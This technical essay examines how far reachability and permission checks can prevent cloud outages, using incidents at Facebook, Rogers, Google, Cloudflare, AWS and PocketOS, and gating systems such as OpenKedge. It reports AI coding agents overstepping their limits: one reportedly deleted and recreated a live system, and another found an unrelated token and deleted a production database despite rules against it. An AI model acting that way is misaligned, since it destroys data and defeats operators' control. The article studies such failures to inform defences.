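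Suppose the agent deletes a database server and creates a new, empty one with the same address, routes and firewall rules. The customers' orders are gone, but every packet that arrived before still arrives. The configuration is the same before and after, so a relational check finds no difference, and every property that held before still holds. Likewise, a policy that lets the database server read "backups/" is still correct when there are no backups, because it only determines which requests AWS allows. Choosing better properties cannot solve this, because any check that reads only the configuration must give the same answer for two systems with the same configuration.

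### Six incidents

It helps to sort real incidents by whether an engineer could have stated the fault as a reachability or permission property and, if so, whether anyone checked that property before the damage happened.

| Incident | What went wrong | Expressible? | Checked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected every data centre | Yes, as reachability | A tool audited the command, but a bug let it through |
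| Rogers, July 2022 | The loss of a routing filter crashed the core routers | Only as a limit on routes | An audit failed to flag the change |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy crashed the program that read it | No | – |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An intended permission change led to a file that crashed the program that read it | No | – |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An AI agent reportedly deleted and recreated a live system | Yes, as a permission | No sign of it |
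| PocketOS, April 2026 | An AI agent deleted a production database | Partly, as a permission | No |

These incidents are famous rather than typical, so readers can't use the table to estimate how often checks would help. It is more useful for showing where the checks would have had to apply.

### Facebook and Rogers

According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the backbone linking its data centres took down all the backbone's connections. This violated the simple property that every data centre must be able to reach every other. NetPlumber had checked the same property on Google's network eight years earlier.

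Facebook had a tool for auditing such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add to its published account. Outsiders therefore don't know which properties the tool checked, or whether the bug was in its model of the network or elsewhere. A gate is a program and can have bugs, so a proof about the configuration depends on the gate working.

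The outage then spread through programs that reacted to it. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, withdraw their BGP announcements when they can't contact the data centres, because this usually means their connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, all of them withdrew their announcements, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. A routing simulator would predict this only if it modelled the servers' health check.

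Engineers couldn't log in to the routers remotely, and many of their internal tools needed DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

The outage at Rogers, a large Canadian telephone and internet company, began when staff removed a filter from some routers while cleaning up their configuration, according to Xona Partners' independent review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The filter had limited which routes passed from BGP into OSPF. Without it, those routers passed their full BGP tables into OSPF, which exhausted the memory and processors of the core routers and crashed them within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call the emergency number. Restoring service took about a day.

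An ordinary reachability check would probably have passed this edit. Batfish computes the tables that routers would settle on, but its simulated routers don't crash when real ones would run out of memory, so packets would still arrive in the model. A condition on the routes themselves, such as allowing only certain addresses to pass from BGP into OSPF, would have exposed the problem. Hoyan's default requirement that all routes outside the intended change stay the same would also have exposed it.

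Rogers also rated the risk of each change to decide how closely to examine it. The edit belonged to the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase as high risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and it rated the sixth as low risk. The edit therefore went ahead without a laboratory test or approval from higher up. The earlier successes were poor evidence that this edit was safe, because they involved different edits.

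The full version of the review, published by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, lists standard protections that Rogers lacked. One is a cap on the number of BGP routes a router may pass into OSPF. Another is overload protection on the core routers, which Xona Partners says could have prevented the failure. These protections act when the flood of routes arrives, so they work even if nobody predicted it.

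Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers managed the routers over the same core network that had failed. Whether engineers can still log in to the routers when the core is down is a reachability property, and Minesweeper can check such properties under link failures. Checking this one beforehand would not have prevented either outage, but it might have shortened both.

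### Two agents with too much access

The accounts of the Cost Explorer outage conflict. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the agent had its operator's permissions and the engineers didn't need that approval.

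Amazon blames a misconfigured role, "not AI", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes a brief interruption of one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 Regions. Amazon doesn't say in its published reply whether Kiro deleted anything. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage that involved another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

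In both accounts, someone had wider permissions than intended, which matters more for verification than the dispute about AI. Zelkova, or the newer tool that combines several policies, could have compared the role with a boundary policy that forbids deleting production systems. Neither account mentions such a comparison. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

If the engineer's job did require the power to delete, the deletion would have passed every permission check. It might also have passed a check of the resulting configuration. If the agent had recreated the environment exactly, a check comparing the first state with the last would have found no difference and missed the harm done in the 13 hours between them.

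More is known about the PocketOS deletion, because both companies published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

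The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. In a post written about 30 hours after the deletion, Crane described the data as lost. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

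Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. A check of the property "no credential that the agent can read may delete a production volume" would have failed before the agent started work.

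A narrower token might not have been enough. Abdelwahab describes project tokens as limited in where they apply, such as to one environment, and mentions no limit on the kind of action. A token created to change the live website's domains might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete its database. A change gate would not have helped either, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway.

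Crane had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they didn't stop it. Railway probably recovered the data from the off-site copies it keeps in case of disasters. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and Railway has now added the same delay to deletions requested by programs.

### Correct permissions, crashed programs

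Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block automated visitors. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains how an intended change to a database's permissions stopped much of that traffic for about three hours. The change let users see descriptions of tables they could already use. A program that regularly requested a list of one table's columns without specifying the database then received extra rows.

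The program used the answer to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, which classifies visitors as people or bots. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the detector uses to classify them. The new file listed more than 200. The software that handles customers' traffic had room for only 200, so it crashed.

Some customers were on an older version of this software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots then turned away real people.

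A check for new access, like the one AWS offers, would have reported that users could now see more table descriptions, and a reviewer would have replied that this was the purpose of the change. An upper limit on permissions could have prevented the extra access only by forbidding the change itself. The program that built the file had come to depend on those extra descriptions being hidden, and nobody had documented that dependence.

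The cause was also hard to find. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages and rebuilding the file every five minutes, so the file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Counting the features before sending out the file would have been a much simpler check, and it would have worked. Cloudflare now plans to treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users.

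Google's outage five months earlier had a similar cause. Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, reproduced Google's incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's Service Control program checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota, a limit on use. In May, engineers released code for a new kind of quota check region by region. They saw no problem because the faulty part ran only when a policy for the new check existed.

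On 12 June, someone added such a policy with some fields left blank. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty code within 40. But one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it.

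A blank field opens no path and grants no permission, so it would not have violated any upper limit on access. A check that required fields are filled in would have caught it. Releasing the code gradually gave little protection because the policy that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Google now intends to roll out such data gradually too.

Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is sensible for quotas, but failing open on authorisation would let in users without permission, which is why Amazon's storage service fails closed when its check for public policies times out.

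Failures of this kind are not new. The Morning Paper's *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of a study of Microsoft Azure, reports that changes in data formats caused 21% of severe incidents that resulted from software bugs. Microsoft was already verifying its network configurations at the time.

### What stays unexamined

Overloaded links can cause an outage while every path stays open. Suppose two links connect an office to its cloud network. Each can carry 10 gigabits per second and currently carries 6. If an agent removes one, the other receives 12 and has to drop some of the traffic. The property "the office can reach the cloud" still holds, because a route exists for every packet. Reachability concerns one packet at a time, whereas load is a sum over all the traffic that crosses a link:

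load(link) = Σ (flows f crossing the link) volume(f) ≤ capacity(link).

Traffic volumes come from measurements or forecasts, not from the configuration. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) report that Hoyan had prevented most reachability errors on Alibaba's wide-area network for more than three years, and that 90% of the outages caused by misconfiguration were related to traffic load.

The running example can suffer other kinds of harm without violating any of its limits:

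| Kind of harm | A change that passes | What might catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data loss | The agent deletes last year's backups to save money | A delay before deletion, or a copy that the agent can't delete |
| Load | It cuts the web servers from ten to two before a sale | A forecast of traffic |
| Programs that read the configuration | It changes a setting to a value that crashes the website's software | A trial on one server |
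| Timing | It replaces the database server at the busiest hour | A check of the intermediate states, or a fixed time for such work |
| Misuse of granted access | It adds customers' home addresses to the nightly sales report | An inspection of the report |

In the last row, every permission is correct. The database server may write files to "reports/" and the partner company may read them, so no request exceeds the upper limit. Zelkova can prove who may open the file, but no policy describes the file's contents.

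Engineers can guard against some of these harms with permission properties that restrict the action instead of the outcome. For example, Zelkova can check that no role available to the agent may delete a backup, but it can't check whether last year's backups still exist, because that isn't a property of the configuration. The restriction also stops the agent from deleting backups that nobody needs, which is a small loss. The same approach fails for crashes and overload because almost any useful edit might cause them, and forbidding all such edits would leave the agent with almost nothing useful to do.

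### Adding dependencies and traffic to the check

A gate can look up some of the missing information outside the configuration. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) tries this with live data from AWS. Like AgentCore Policy, it uses Cedar rules to decide whether a request goes ahead, but it also gives those rules facts about the current state of the system.

An agent that wants to shut down a machine submits a proposal instead of calling AWS. OpenKedge looks up which other resources depend on the machine, using AWS Config, and how much traffic is arriving, using data from the load balancer. If the rules approve, it writes a contract

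C = (a, r, t),

where a is the permitted action, r the resource and t the time limit. It then issues temporary credentials that cover only this contract, and records each step in a log. So if the agent goes wrong after approval, it can damage only the resource named in the contract. The rules can also protect recent human decisions, for instance by refusing an agent's update if a person changed the same record within the past hour and the agent has a low trust score.

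He and Yu simulated two infrastructure mistakes. In one, an agent proposed shutting down a machine it thought was unused, although other programs depended on it. In the other, an agent proposed reducing a cluster's capacity during peak traffic. OpenKedge refused both proposals.

That is evidence that the mechanism can use such facts when somebody has written the right rule. The paper tests only two scenarios and gives no rate of wrongly refused proposals, so it doesn't establish how often the mechanism would stop real mistakes. He and Yu name the reliance on handwritten rules as a limitation. They also state a theorem that every state the system reaches results from valid changes, but "valid" means approved by those rules, so the theorem doesn't show that the changes are harmless.

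The speed tests are more extensive. With 10,000 proposals submitted concurrently, evaluating the rules took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes per second. At these speeds, the decision step probably wouldn't slow an agent down.

Checks against live data can also miss harmful changes. Cutting a cluster's capacity may look safe at three in the morning, when traffic is low, but overload the cluster six hours later. A machine that an accounting program contacts once a month may show no traffic on the day of the check.

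In the PocketOS case, a rule against deleting storage attached to a running service could have blocked the deletion, but only if the agent had no token that bypassed the check. The same rule might have applied to the Cost Explorer system. It would not have helped Cloudflare or Google, because a list of connected resources would not have shown Cloudflare's dependence on a query that lacked a filter, or Google's dependence on a few lines of code that had never run.

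### How many outages could checks prevent?

No one has published the share of all cloud outages that reachability and permission checks would have prevented, but several studies of individual operators give partial answers.

The most favourable figure comes from Alibaba, where Yuan and colleagues report that misconfiguration's share of network incidents fell from 56% to 5%. Of every 100 incidents at the start, 44 had other causes. If that number stayed the same, about 2.3 misconfiguration incidents would remain, because 2.3 / (2.3 + 44) ≈ 0.05. The total would then have fallen from 100 to about 46, so Hoyan and the other improvements made during those years would have prevented a little over half of the network's incidents. Reachability checks are only part of what Hoyan does, so they would account for only part of that reduction.

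Configuration checks could have prevented a smaller share of outages at Microsoft. The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017) describes two years of outage data in which software bugs caused 36% of outages and human error 6%. Data Center Knowledge adds that hardware failures caused 29%. The remaining 29% covers all other causes, including faulty configurations, so a check that caught every faulty configuration would have prevented at most 29% of the outages.

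In *CrossCheck* (2026), Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues studied the major outages of a large cloud provider's wide-area network between 2019 and 2024. The most common cause, behind over a third of them, was wrong input to the central program that controls the network. In some cases the traffic data was incomplete, and in others the network map was wrong. A verifier that relied on the same map would have approved the resulting routes.

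CrossCheck compares these inputs with signals from the routers and warns operators when they disagree. It ran alongside a live network for four weeks without controlling anything. Krentsel and colleagues say it would have prevented the past incidents, though they already knew what had gone wrong in each.

All these figures count outages or incidents that disrupted a service, so they provide little information about leaks. A storage bucket that strangers can read keeps working normally, and the mistakes Zelkova is best at finding would rarely appear in such figures.
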